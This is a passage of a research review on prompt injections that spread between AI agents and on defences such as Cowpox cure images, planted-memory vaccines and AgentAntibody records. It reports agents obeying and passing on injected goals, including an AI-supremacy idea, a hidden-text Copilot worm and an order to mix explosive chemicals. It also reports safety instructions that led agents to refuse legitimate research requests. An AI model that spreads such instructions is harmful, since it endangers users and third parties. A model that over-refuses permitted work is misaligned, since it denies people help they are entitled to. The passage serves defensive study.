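*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with messages that openly try to persuade. A "mind virus" here is an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on. In one experiment, an infected agent messaged five others working on a coding project. An idea about the supremacy of AI over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it, but harmless ideas such as a love of whales spread more widely. Ideas rarely spread far when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest.

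A second experiment used a chain of agents that met briefly and then lost their conversation history. An idea persisted only if it was saved to a file. The most effective file was SOUL.md, whose content the software adds to the agent's system prompt. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) reports that 88% of attempts to pass on an infection used this file, and that 55% of those infected the next agent. Ordinary files accounted for the other 12% of attempts and worked about 17% of the time. Message tags would offer little protection, because text received from another agent in one session becomes part of the agent's own instructions in the next.

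Ideas often changed as they passed along the chain. A message about American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on their Linux servers, and spread about as well as before. The most stable ideas came with instructions to copy part of the text word for word, which Lee and Tiwari also used. Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that an idea spreads if its reproduction number is above one, meaning that each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of infecting one of them.

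A short warning about such ideas in the system prompt stopped nearly all spread. The researchers then spent 15 rounds adapting the messages to get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Xakep, none of more than 150 variants infected more than one agent in the chain. That is better evidence than a test against a fixed attack, though Haiku was already one of the more resistant models. Warnings don't always work this well. Qiao and colleagues also gave their agent a warning, but most web-page injections still got through. The newer model or the more specific warning could explain the difference.

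### Demonstrations and incidents

The closest thing to a worm in a widely used product is a demonstration on Microsoft Copilot for Word. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, describes how Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document as tiny white text on a white background. Copilot discards colour and font size before it processes a document, so it reads the hidden text like any other text. When someone uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, but two attempts to fix it failed, and Måløy published his findings after 144 days with no fix in place. Each new infection still requires a person to reuse an infected document, so the speed of an outbreak would depend on how often people do this.

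OpenAI has found similar behaviour in simulations. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that the company disclosed the results of its internal testing system GPT-Red on September 25, 2026. Agents copied malicious instructions into their own emails and files, and also into code comments, according to Antipov (2026) in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools and plans to train future models against such copying. Outside commentators also recommend limiting which agents can write or send anything.

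In one real incident, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a public wiki, according to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The incident involved no reported injection. No public report up to early October 2026 seems to document an attacker's instruction spreading between deployed agents. The lack of reports is only weak reassurance, because an infected Word document looks normal to its users, who would have little reason to report it.

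## Immunity by a competing harmless image

A virus image spreads only while it scores higher in retrieval than the other images in an agent's album, so a defender can counter it with one that scores higher. Wu and colleagues built a defence called Cowpox on this idea. A few defended agents detect the virus image, build a cure image that outscores it, and pass the cure on in their ordinary chats. The cure can't stop an instruction that has already left the image and is spreading as text.

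Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that satisfies their condition, β ≤ 2γ. Cowpox is meant to lower β, because an agent that retrieves the cure doesn't pass on the virus, and in effect to raise γ, because an infected agent that receives the cure starts to behave normally again.

The defender has full access to a few agents, including the parameters of their VLM and retrieval encoder, but can't change the others. These other agents need no new software, because they store and retrieve the cure like any other image.

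### From a harmful answer to a cure

Suppose Omarquy, the deer from the sample chat, is a defended agent, and its partner carries the virus image. The partner asks the harmful question, and Omarquy's model gives the harmful answer, as an undefended agent's model would. Omarquy's software then inserts the answer into a template chosen at random from a pool and uses it to prompt a language model to judge whether the text is malicious. If the model classifies it as malicious, the software builds a cure from the suspect picture and the chat record, and puts it in Omarquy's album in place of the virus. Whenever Omarquy later retrieves the cure as a questioner, its partner stores a copy.

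A defended agent therefore isn't resistant, because it has to misbehave at least once before the defence can start. The model that does the checking, which Wu and colleagues call the inspector, reads the agent's answer but not the image. An image that spreads well but seldom makes its carriers misbehave would give the inspector little to detect. An injected tool call might also get through, because an instruction to email a calendar doesn't look malicious. Wu and colleagues tested the inspector on harmful text from AdvBench and on ordinary chats, so its performance on tool calls is unknown.

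### Two ways to build the cure

The software can repair the virus image or start from a harmless picture. In both cases it uses the gradient method, as the attacker does, to make the picture score highly against the plans that infected agents write. Let *S*(*x*, *P*) be the retrieval score of picture *x* against query *P*, and let *μ′* be a query written by an agent whose chat history contains the harmful text. For a repaired cure, the software looks for a change *φ* to the virus image *x*<sub>v</sub> that solves

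$$\max_{\varphi}\ \big\{S(x_v+\varphi,\mu')+L\big(M(x_v+\varphi,q),\mu'\big)\big\}$$

where *M* is the VLM, *q* is the question, and *L* measures how far the model's output is from the harmful text. The first term makes agents retrieve the picture and the second makes it harmless.

In practice, Wu and colleagues dropped the second term. They found that raising the retrieval score alone usually made the picture lose its harmful effect, given enough optimisation steps. They suggest this is probably similar to the way a neural network forgets an old task when it learns a new one. This is plausible, because the harmful effect depends on exact pixel values and nothing in the simplified search preserves them.

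Repair makes sense when the virus image began as a useful photograph, for example one that an agent took itself. If the attacker started from meaningless noise, there is nothing to recover, and the software builds a substitute cure from a harmless picture *x*<sub>b</sub>. It asks the VLM for a caption *C* of that picture and then solves

$$\max_{\varphi}\ \big\{S(x_b+\varphi,\mu')+S(x_b+\varphi,C)\big\}$$

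The caption term keeps the picture easy to retrieve in ordinary conversations about its content. The defended agent must have stored harmless pictures from earlier chats to choose from. The search stops as soon as the picture's score against *μ′* reaches that of the virus, so its lead over the virus can be very small.

A cure is easier to build than a virus because it only has to be retrieved. In Wu and colleagues' mixed population, the variety of models hindered the virus but hardly affected the cure, since the defender could ignore the VLMs.

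### What a cured agent still carries

Wu and colleagues documented the infection of an agent called Mary. In round 25, Mary receives a cure from another agent, Leanna. In round 26, Mary is the questioner and retrieves the cure because it scores slightly higher than the virus. Mary then asks an ordinary question about the cure and passes it on. The virus image is still in Mary's album, because only defended agents replace it.

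In a summary for lay readers, Wu and colleagues compare the cures to vaccines and write that the cures can train agents to recognise and resist threats. This is misleading, since Mary's model hasn't changed. If Mary retrieved the virus again, it would presumably produce the harmful text again.

The cure protects Mary only while it stays in the album, so a cure that arrives in round 25 stops working around round 45. If another carrier gave Mary a new copy of the virus in round 30, that copy would last until about round 50, and Mary could infect others again during the roughly five rounds without the cure. Even without that copy, Mary could catch the virus again once the cure was gone.

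Wu and colleagues observed this forgetting when they varied the album from 5 to 15 pictures. With smaller albums, fewer agents were misbehaving at the peak, because agents lost the virus sooner. But more agents had been infected at least once by the end. Agents also lost the cure sooner, so some that had received it before encountering the virus presumably became infected later.

Longer chat histories helped the defence. As histories grew from three to five to seven records, infections peaked lower and fewer remained. The cure is designed to outscore the virus when an agent's history contains harmful text, and a longer history retains that text for longer. Agents with longer histories kept retrieving the cure, and so kept spreading it, for more rounds after they recovered.

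### A model with three kinds of agent

The earlier spread equation has only infected and clean agents. Wu and colleagues add cured agents, meaning those that retrieve the cure. Let *r* be the share of infected agents, *q* the share of cured agents, and *s* = 1 − *r* − *q* the share that are neither. Four probabilities describe what can happen to the answerer in a chat:

| Questioner | Answerer before the chat | Answerer afterwards | Probability |
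|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | Clean | Infected | β |
| Cured | Clean | Cured | δ |
| Cured | Infected | Cured | ε |
| Infected | Cured | Infected | η |

Under random pairing, each of these meetings occurs at half the product of the two shares, so

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dr}{dt}&=\frac12\left[\beta rs+\eta rq-\varepsilon rq\right]\\
\frac{dq}{dt}&=\frac12\left[\delta qs+\varepsilon rq-\eta rq\right]
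\end{aligned}$$

These equations have no simple solution, but the odds of infection, *r*/*q*, are easy to follow. Dividing the first equation by *r*, the second by *q*, and subtracting gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{r}{q}=\frac12\left[(\beta-\delta)s-(\varepsilon-\eta)(r+q)\right]$$

While many agents are still clean, the virus can gain on the cure by reaching them faster (β > δ). But no agent in this model ever loses an image, so the clean agents gradually run out. Once every agent is either infected or cured, *s* is zero and *r* + *q* is one. Counting *t* from that point,

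$$\frac{r(t)}{q(t)}=\frac{r(0)}{q(0)}\,e^{-(\varepsilon-\eta)t/2}$$

The outcome now depends only on whether the cure converts infected agents more often than the virus converts cured ones. If ε − η is 0.4, the odds fall by a factor of *e*<sup>0.2</sup> per round, or a hundredfold in about 23 rounds. A population that started half infected and half cured would then be about 1% infected.

If ε equals η, the odds never change. A population that is 60% infected when no clean agents remain stays 60% infected. Wu and colleagues first state that ε ≥ η is sufficient for an effective cure, but their proof covers only ε > η, and the claim is false when ε = η.

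The proof also assumes that δ equals ε and that agents never lose an image. The first assumption affects only the speed of recovery, because the clean agents run out for any δ above zero. The second is more serious, because if agents lose images, there are always some clean agents, and the cure has to keep reaching them.

Suppose agents lose both images at a rate of 0.05, β is 0.9 and ε − η is 0.4. With these losses added to the equations, a population free of the virus can keep out a new copy only if δ is above about 0.26. An agent that picked at random from ten pictures would pass on the cure with a probability of only 0.1, so the cure needs some advantage in retrieval even among healthy agents, whose histories contain no harmful text. The caption term in the substitute cure may provide this advantage, but Wu and colleagues don't report δ.

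They also treat ε > η as equivalent to the cure having a higher average retrieval score than the virus. This isn't quite right, because retrieval depends on which picture scores higher for each plan, not on the size of the lead. If the cure leads by 0.1 on four plans out of ten and trails by 0.01 on the other six, it has the higher average, but an agent with both pictures retrieves the virus 60% of the time. If conversion depended only on retrieval, the cure would have to outscore the virus on 70% of plans to produce a difference of 0.4.

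### Most agents recover, but most are infected first

Wu and colleagues tested Cowpox on 128 agents running LLaVA-1.5 over 64 rounds, with four agents defended. In the table, each cell gives the result with repaired cures, with substitute cures and with no defence.

| Alteration to the virus image | Peak current rate | Current rate, round 50 | Cumulative rate, round 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, 6 pixels | 74.2% / 73.4% / 99.2% | 3.1% / 3.1% / 93.8% | 90.6% / 89.8% / 100% |
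| Frame, 8 pixels | 75.8% / 78.1% / 99.2% | 1.6% / 0.0% / 98.8% | 91.4% / 92.2% / 100% |
| Whole picture, limit 8 | 55.5% / 54.7% / 99.2% | 3.1% / 0.8% / 96.9% | 83.6% / 84.4% / 93.8% |
| Whole picture, limit 16 | 68.8% / 71.1% / 100% | 2.3% / 3.1% / 93.8% | 89.8% / 90.6% / 100% |

The apparent copying error is in the undefended results for the six-pixel frame and the limit of 16. One defended row, for repaired cures at the limit of 16, also has a current rate at round 16 (32.0%) above the cumulative rate (30.5%), which is impossible. But the results for the eight-pixel frame and the limit of 8 have no such problems and show the same pattern, so the large difference at round 50 is probably real.

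Cowpox reduced misbehaviour to about 3% because the protection spread from the four agents to the others. According to the herd immunity calculation, four agents that only blocked the virus would have had almost no effect.

The fall in infections roughly matches the three-state model. With the six-pixel frame and repaired cures, the current rate went from 55.5% at round 32 to 3.1% at round 50. The odds of infection therefore fell about 39-fold in 18 rounds, which implies an ε − η of about 0.4. The other runs give values between about 0.4 and 0.55, apart from one that reached zero infections. But the fall was uneven. The rate was apparently down to 10% by round 38, which implies an ε − η of about 0.8 until then and only about 0.2 afterwards. The final 3.1% is only four agents, so chance plays a large part at the end.

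The cumulative rates are much less impressive. In three of the four settings, about 90% of agents had misbehaved at least once by round 32. Wu and colleagues conclude that defending 3% of the agents saved nearly 10% from infection, or about a dozen out of 128. In a later retest by Ma and colleagues, the cumulative rate reached about 94% to 100% in most settings.

Ending the outbreak after 40 rounds prevents most of the damage if infected agents write offensive sentences. But if each infected agent deletes a folder or leaks a password the first time it misbehaves, nearly all the damage is done before the cure takes over.

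Wu and colleagues consider repaired cures stronger than substitute cures, because the virus image already has a high retrieval score and needs only a few more optimisation steps. But repaired cures cut the current rate to 10% only one or two rounds sooner, and substitute cures left fewer infections at round 50 in two of the four settings.

The scores GPT-4o gave the agents' replies to ordinary requests had dropped sharply during the outbreak, but they recovered as the cure spread. Cowpox barely changed the scores in a population with no virus.

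### Why the cure arrives late

The virus spreads freely until it reaches a defended agent. If it infects a population of *N* agents in random order and *κ* of them are defended, the first defended agent is, on average, the (*N* + 1)/(*κ* + 1)th to be infected. With four defended agents out of 128, this is about the 26th, by which time a fifth of the population is infected. The inspector then has to recognise the harmful answer, and the defended agent has to become a questioner before it can pass on the cure. Meanwhile, the number of carriers can grow by almost half each round.

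Defending more agents makes the cure appear sooner. With 16 defended agents, the first of them to be infected would be about the eighth agent infected overall. Wu and colleagues tested the system with 0 to 16 defended agents. As the number rose, the peak current infection rate fell from 100% to nearly 40%, the cumulative rate also fell, and the virus began to lose its ability to spread about ten rounds earlier. Defending an eighth of the agents instead of 3% therefore helps a lot if the goal is to limit first infections, although the cure eventually takes over in both cases.

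They also increased the population from 128 to 512 agents while keeping four defended. Infections peaked later and at a higher level. By the same formula, about a fifth of the population is infected when the virus first reaches a defended agent, as in the smaller population, but that is now about 100 agents, and there is only one copy of the cure. The cure saved more agents from infection than it did in the smaller population, but a smaller share of the total.

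Because the cure also grows exponentially, even a very large population could recover. If one cured agent faced 127 infected ones and ε − η were 0.4, the infection would fall to about 1% in 47 rounds. With a million infected agents, this would take about 92 rounds, but practically all of them would have misbehaved by then.

### What the inspector's mistakes cost

In the experiments, the inspector was the same VLM that the agents used, and it answered only yes or no. Wu and colleagues tried asking it once and asking it three times, counting an output as harmful if any answer was yes.

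| Method | Correct | Harmless text flagged | Harmful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 84.7% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Asked three times | 89.1% | 7.9% | 3.0% |

The last two columns are labeled as false positive and false negative rates, but each row adds to 100%, so the figures are probably shares of the whole test set. The true error rates would then be higher. For example, if half the samples were harmful, the inspector missed a quarter of the harmful ones when asked once and 6% when asked three times.

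Wu and colleagues argue that missed infections matter little, since a defended agent is usually exposed to the virus several times. If the inspector missed a quarter of harmful answers and its mistakes were independent, it would miss three in a row less than 2% of the time. But the virus makes every agent produce the same text, so an inspector that misclassifies it once may well do so again. The random templates reduce this problem by varying the question, though the researchers don't measure by how much. They suggest replacing the inspector with a specialised safety model such as Llama Guard.

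They also expect false alarms to do little damage, because only a few agents run the inspector. However, each alarm makes the software build a new cure, which spreads to undefended agents. Four defended agents give about 128 answers in 64 rounds, so a false positive rate of 3% to 6% would create about four to seven unnecessary cures. The unchanged scores in the virus-free population suggest such cures do little harm, at least over one short run.

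### Recovering the original picture

A repaired cure is supposed to restore what the picture showed before the attack. To test this, Wu and colleagues made 200 virus images from ordinary album pictures and repaired them by raising only the retrieval score. They then compared the agents' answers about the virus and the cure with their answers about the original picture. Answers about the virus shared almost no wording with the originals, with BLEU scores of 0.01 or less, while answers about the cure scored between 0.82 and 0.87. A CLIP-based measure of similarity in meaning rose from about 0.6 for the virus to 0.9 for the cure.

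In one example, an agent describes the original image as people on a dirt road, some of them carrying backpacks. An agent asked about the cure again describes people walking down a dirt road, but says that some are riding horses. The second description keeps the subject but not every detail, so an agent that needed to read a label or count objects might get the wrong answer.

These averages support the claim that raising the retrieval score usually removes the harmful effect, but they don't show how often a cure still produces harmful output. That figure would be more useful to a defender, because the simplified repair procedure doesn't check that the finished picture is harmless. A picture whose repair failed would spread through the population better than the original virus and still cause harm. Defenders could guard against this with little compute by running the cure through the VLM with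 a few different chat histories before releasing it.

### An attacker who has the cure

An attacker who controls some of the agents will eventually receive the cure and can use it as the starting point for a better virus. Wu and colleagues tested this adaptive attack on 128 agents with substitute cures. The attacker optimised the cure image further so that it would score higher in retrieval and again produce the harmful text, then released it at round 65. A second outbreak followed, but it peaked much lower than the first.

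They attribute this to the cure's score, which is already so high that the attacker has trouble beating it while also forcing the harmful output. The defended agents can also respond to the new virus with a new cure.

Releasing one virus after a successful recovery is a limited test. An attacker could prepare several improved viruses and release each as soon as the previous cure began to spread. The attacker could also target the inspector instead of retrieval, by choosing harmful output that reads as innocent. The random templates are meant to make this harder, but the test didn't include such an attack. In another experiment, ten different viruses circulated at once and agents chose among their three highest-scoring pictures with different probabilities. This is harder for the defence because a slightly higher score no longer guarantees that agents retrieve the cure. Wu and colleagues plot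 the outcome but do not discuss it.

### Does every virus have a cure?

Wu and colleagues claim that for any virus image *v* there is a cure *c* with *S*(*c*, *μ′*) ≥ *S*(*v*, *μ′*). They argue that the defender and attacker both look for the picture with the highest retrieval score, but the attacker can use only pictures that make the model produce the harmful text. The defender's best picture must therefore score at least as high as the attacker's.

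The reasoning is valid but proves very little, because it omits the requirement that a cure be harmless. Without that requirement, the inequality holds even if *c* is the virus image itself. With it, the attacker chooses among images that cause the harmful output and the defender among images that don't. Neither set contains the other, so the size argument no longer applies. If the highest-scoring image were harmful, every harmless image might score lower, and that virus would have no cure.

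This could happen because the cure has to match plans written by agents whose histories contain the harmful text, and the pictures that match those plans best might also be more likely than average to bring out that text. Wu and colleagues don't examine this possibility.

There are still good reasons to expect a cure in most cases. The attacker needs a picture that makes the model produce one particular sentence in many different conversations, which is difficult to achieve. Nearly any picture avoids producing that sentence, so the defender has far more pictures to choose from. The attacker usually also has to keep the changes small enough to escape notice, whereas the defender only has to keep the picture useful. In the experiments, the cures outscored the viruses often enough to end the outbreaks. Those experiments covered one main VLM and attacks of four strengths, so they do not guarantee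 a cure for every virus. A guarantee would need a proof that takes harmlessness into account.

Even a valid proof that a cure exists wouldn't show that a defended agent can find it in time. The gradient search may stop at a local optimum. The cure also has to outscore the virus for the many plans that different agents write, but the software builds it from the few chats that one defended agent has seen.

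### Limits that Wu and colleagues acknowledge

A successful cure can make conversations repetitive. Wu and colleagues found that defended agents tend to pick only one or two cures, especially when many agents are infected, probably because the defended agents' roles stay the same. As these pictures spread, more agents talk about the same subjects. Ma and colleagues later made this loss of variety their main objection to the approach. Wu and colleagues suggest temporarily switching off retrieval in the defended agents and making them send cures built from a different picture each time. This would vary the conversation, but each cure would still replace a picture that an agent might have needed.

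The cure also doesn't restore the ordinary picture that the virus image pushed out when it entered an album. The paper's only remedy for now is to have defended agents back up the pictures they see during normal chats, which doesn't protect pictures held only by undefended agents.

The last limitation is that all the experiments use the same simulated environment. Systems with other procedures would need a modified attack and a modified defence. Wu and colleagues expect Cowpox to work in most places where the attack works, since it spreads by the same mechanism. That seems reasonable for the spread of the cure, but the defence also needs a defended agent to encounter the virus early and an inspector to recognise the harm. In a fixed team where the virus never reaches a defended agent, for example, no agent would build a cure. The cure also spreads only if undefended agents keep accepting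 images optimised to spread, whoever made them.

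## Planted memories and learned attack patterns as vaccines

A vaccine is meant to change how an agent responds to the virus, whereas a cure image only keeps the agent from retrieving it. The defender gives the agent material before an attack so that the agent recognises or refuses it. This material can be an invented memory of handling an attack safely, or a record of an attack pattern that the agent's software matches against new content. Both have worked in tests with text, but there is much less evidence for images.

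### How a memory changes a response

A language model bases each reply on everything in its prompt, including the record of earlier exchanges. If the prompt contains an example of how to handle a certain kind of message, the model tends to handle similar messages the same way. Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, describe this as a change in the probability that an agent takes action *A* when it receives input *Q*, from Pr(*A* | *Q*) to Pr(*A* | *Q*, *H*), where *H* is a set of examples in the prompt. The defender chooses *H* to make the right action more likely when *Q* contains an attack, without changing the model's parameters.

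Suppose Omarquy's chat history contains an invented exchange in which a stranger asks Omarquy for its owner's calendar, and Omarquy refuses and warns its partner. When Omarquy later receives a real request to forward the owner's contacts, the model reads the invented refusal along with the request, which makes another refusal more likely.

The defender only edits the prompt, so this defense also works on closed models. But the protection lasts only as long as the example stays in the prompt. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, that would be three rounds unless the software kept it there longer.

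### Seven agents in a chemistry laboratory

Peigné and colleagues published their test of planted memories in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in April 2025. They simulated an automated chemistry laboratory in which seven agents work to improve the production of a porous crystalline material. Atlas manages the project, Bohr reviews the literature, Curie writes models and code, Deng operates a robot, Edison designs equipment, Faraday advises on chemistry and safety, and Gauss analyses data. The agents can message each other and run programs.

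After the team has processed two messages, the experimenters send a malicious message to one randomly chosen agent. They exclude Atlas because of its authority, and Deng because it would probably follow the message's instructions at once without spreading them. The attacker wants the robot to mix chemicals that explode. All twelve versions of the message tell the agent to inform the rest of the team.

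In one run, Faraday received the message and told Curie that an urgent client order took priority over everything else. Curie suspended its work and reported this to Atlas. Atlas told Deng to prepare the robot, and Deng ran the program. The agents reworded the order at each step, and Peigné and colleagues found that most of the spread happened through such rewording. Lee and Tiwari's self-copying prompt failed when an agent didn't reproduce it, but this attack could spread as long as each agent passed on the goal.

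The experimenters tested four defences, applying each to every agent. *Passive instructions* in the system prompt tell the agent to watch for jailbreak attempts and follow its usual rules. *Active instructions* also tell it to alert other agents. A *passive vaccine* is an invented memory in which the agent ignores a malicious order, such as one to flood the laboratory to test the drains. In an *active vaccine*, the agent also warns a colleague, for example after an order to send the microscopes to an outside address. The vaccines are the first entries in the agent's history. None of them mentions an explosion, so the agent has to generalise from other kinds of sabotage.

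Passive vaccines are meant to help agents resist malicious messages, while active vaccines are also meant to stop those messages from spreading. In one run with active vaccines, a malicious message compromised an agent named Edison, but the agents that Edison contacted didn't comply and warned the others.

### Explosions and cooperation

Peigné and colleagues ran each combination of model and defence 36 times and counted the runs that ended without an explosion. In a separate experiment to measure cooperation, they took 30 agents with seven-message histories from undefended runs, added a defence, and sent each agent six unusual but harmless requests. GPT-4o judged whether the agent followed them. Each cell below gives the share of runs without an explosion, followed by the share of unusual requests accepted.

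| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccines | Active vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1% / 91.7% | 72.2% / 80.0% | 66.7% / 87.8% | 94.4% / 97.2% | 80.6% / 95.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% / 64.4% | 100% / 29.4% | 100% / 42.8% | 94.4% / 63.9% | 91.7% / 62.8% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 80.6% / 97.8% | 94.4% / 68.3% | 91.7% / 74.4% | 77.8% / 96.7% | 97.2% / 97.2% |
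| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 80.6% / 91.7% | 100% / 26.1% | 100% / 16.7% | 100% / 91.7% | 94.4% / 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% / 92.2% | 69.4% / 63.9% | 80.6% / 77.8% | 50.0% / 91.1% | 86.1% / 90.6% |
| Published average | 76.7% / 87.1% | 87.2% / 52.3% | 87.8% / 60.7% | 83.3% / 87.5% | 90.0% / 87.6% |

The published cooperation averages differ by up to about a point from the means of the table's five rows. The paper also reports 5,400 trials, but the design it describes gives 4,500. Both discrepancies would make sense if the researchers had tested a sixth model and left it out of the table.

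Active vaccines reduced explosions from 42 in 180 runs to 18. Active instructions reduced them to 22, which is too close to 18 to rank the two defences. More than half of the vaccines' improvement came from GPT-4o mini, where explosions fell from 18 to 5. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they rose from 5 to 7, which could easily be chance.

Passive vaccines prevented every explosion on the August version of GPT-4o but made no real difference on the May version. A vaccine should therefore be retested whenever the model changes, even if the model's name stays the same.

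Counting explosions measures the spread only indirectly, because a run counts as robust even if the whole team accepts the malicious order but nobody runs the program, or if the agents stop exchanging messages. Peigné and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the agents' responses, from actively resisting the order to actively promoting it. Both vaccines and instructions reduced the number of compromised messages. The largest reduction they report is 2.8 messages, for GPT-4 Turbo with passive instructions. They chart the results for each model but don't give the other figures.

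### Does security cost cooperation?

The paper's title refers to a "security tax", and its abstract says that the defences tend to reduce collaboration. By the paper's own measure, this is true of the safety instructions but not of the vaccines. Instructions lowered acceptance of harmless requests on all five models, though by only four points for GPT-3.5 Turbo with active instructions. On the August version of GPT-4o, active instructions lowered acceptance from 91.7% to 16.7%. No vaccine lowered it by more than two points on any model. With passive vaccines, the August version of GPT-4o had no explosions and was as cooperative as without a defence.

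An invented memory may do less harm than a general warning because it gives the agent a specific example of what to refuse, while the warning leaves the agent to decide what is suspicious. Peigné and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The measure of cooperation is also narrow. The six requests include finding the lethal concentration of vaporised cleaning products and studying the neurotoxic effects of pesticide residues. The requests are for legitimate research that sounds dangerous, so the test mainly measures how easily alarming wording triggers a refusal. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is only a proxy for collaboration and suggest measuring what the whole team achieves.

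The vaccines could cause harm that this test doesn't detect. In one of the active vaccine memories, the agent receives an urgent order to evacuate the laboratory because of possible contamination. It tells a colleague that the instruction is malicious and that work should continue. In a real laboratory, following this example could put people in danger. None of the six test requests was an urgent safety order, so the experiment could not show whether vaccinated agents ignore real emergencies.

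All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experimenters wrote the attacks without trying to get past the vaccines.

### Storing the pattern of an attack

A planted memory describes one invented incident, and the defender has to guess which incidents will be useful. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent's software build records from attacks that got through. It is also meant for cases where the attacker's request fits the user's task. For example, if a user asks an agent to handle requests for a report, sending the report to an outsider fits the instruction, but the user may still expect to be asked first.

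Each record, which Weng and colleagues call an antibody, describes an attack in three parts:

- *Intent* is what the text tries to make the agent do.
- *Mechanism* is how the text presents this, for example as an order from an authority or a necessary first step.
- *Goal impact* is how the action would advance or change the user's task, or exploit something the user left unclear.

The record also lists conditions that indicate an attack, exclusions that indicate a harmless case, a threshold, and a response. It leaves out names, addresses and the attacker's exact words so it can match the same attack in a different form.

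When new content arrives, a language model describes every passage that could influence the agent, including harmless ones, using the same three parts. A quick search picks out the most similar records. The model then compares each of these with the passage and gives the three parts scores between 0 and 1, written *s*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>m</sub> and *s*<sub>g</sub>. The overall score is

$$C=\frac{s_i+s_m+s_g}{3}\times G$$

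*G* is the share of attack conditions that hold, or zero if any exclusion holds. If *C* reaches the record's threshold, the software applies the record's response.

### A request for a financial report

In an example from Weng and colleagues, the user has asked the agent to "handle incoming requests for the Q3 financial report". An outside company emails a request for the report, which it says it needs to complete a review.

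The agent's library contains a record of an earlier attack in which an outsider presented a request for internal material as routine work. The record's two attack conditions are that the material is not public and would leave its trusted circle, and that the user has not authorised this. The record excludes cases where the user has explicitly approved the transfer or the recipient is inside the organisation. Its threshold is 0.75.

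The email scores 1.00 for intent, 0.75 for mechanism and 1.00 for goal impact, so *C* is 2.75/3, or about 0.92. Both conditions hold and neither exclusion applies, so *G* is 1. The score is therefore about 0.92, and the record matches. If the report were public, only one of the two conditions would hold, and the score would fall to 0.46, below the threshold. If the user had already approved the transfer, the score would be zero.

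The response blocks only the sending of this report to this address. The agent still finds the report, notes who asked for it, and asks the user whether to share it. When Weng and colleagues instead made the agent abandon the whole task after every match, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 57.5% to 13.8% on one benchmark and from 99.0% to 21.0% on another.

The exclusions could be a weak point. If an attacker got the matching model to classify the transfer as user-approved, the score would drop to zero even if everything else matched.

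### Revising the records

Feedback applies to a single action. If the user reports that an attack succeeded and no record had matched, the software creates a new record from the attack. If a record matched but failed to prevent the harm, the software first strengthens that record's response. If the user reports a false alarm, the software narrows the record, for example by adding an exclusion. When the agent blocks something and the user says nothing, as in the example, the software mainly counts the encounter, because the block could have been a mistake.

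Before saving a change, the software removes specific names and addresses and replays the incident to check that the revised record handles it correctly. *Membrane* (2026) similarly guards against excessive refusals by storing each attack pattern with a harmless counterpart. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), which builds a growing library of policies from the agent's past runs, points out that a memory that anyone can influence gives attackers a lasting way in.

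Weng and colleagues' results support storing attack patterns rather than the attacker's exact text. When they had the records store the text itself, the attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 100% on their own benchmark and from 11.7% to 27.5% on a benchmark of open-ended tasks.

### What the combined score means

The tests used three benchmarks. AgentDojo contains common tasks with tools, such as banking and travel. AgentDyn contains longer tasks in which the agent needs to follow some instructions from third parties. Weng and colleagues built the third, LatentBoundaryBench, around private rules such as asking before paying a new recipient. Nine kinds of agent each faced 80 attacks, and the experimenters repeated the tests with four models.

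The combined score is the harmonic mean of security and usefulness. If *a* is the share of attacks that succeed and *u* is the share of user tasks completed under attack, it is

$$\frac{2(1-a)u}{(1-a)+u}$$

A defence that blocks everything scores poorly because its *u* is close to zero. The table adds scores for undefended agents. These scores and the vaccinated score for AgentDyn are calculated from the published rates with the same formula.

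| Benchmark | No defence | Best other defence | AgentAntibody, no initial records | AgentAntibody with vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 60% | 70.4% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| AgentDyn | 55% | 41.4% | 68.6% | 65% |
| LatentBoundaryBench | 13% | 13.2% | 95.7% | 98.5% |
| All three | 43% | 36.6% | 81.1% | 81.4% |

The best other defence varies by benchmark, but over all three it is MELON, which reruns each task in masked form and compares the tool calls. The headline comparison, 81.1% for AgentAntibody against 36.6% for MELON, overstates AgentAntibody's advantage because MELON scored lower than undefended agents. AgentAntibody's lead over undefended agents is 38 points. MELON stopped more than 95% of attacks in every test, but on LatentBoundaryBench it also stopped nearly all the legitimate work.

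Nearly three quarters of that lead comes from LatentBoundaryBench, where the rules are hidden from the agents and only AgentAntibody receives feedback from which to learn them. The result shows that feedback is valuable when a rule is unstated, but it isn't a fair comparison of ways to recognise attacks. On the other two benchmarks, the gain depends on the model. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash already resisted most attacks, and AgentAntibody raised their scores by less than seven points. On AgentDojo, it raised the scores of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash by more than 20 points.

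### The first few attacks

When the agents started with no records, the cumulative attack success rate was 35.0% after five attacks and 6.1% after 80, averaged over the three benchmarks. That is just under two successes in the first five attacks and about three in the next 75, or a success rate of about 4% for those 75.

By the end, each library held only 2.44 records on average, and about 90% of encounters reused an existing record. This suggests that the records generalise well, but also that the attacks were not very varied. On LatentBoundaryBench, for example, each agent faced only two kinds of violation, so two good records could cover all 80 attacks. The attacks came from fixed benchmarks and were not adapted to the agent's records.

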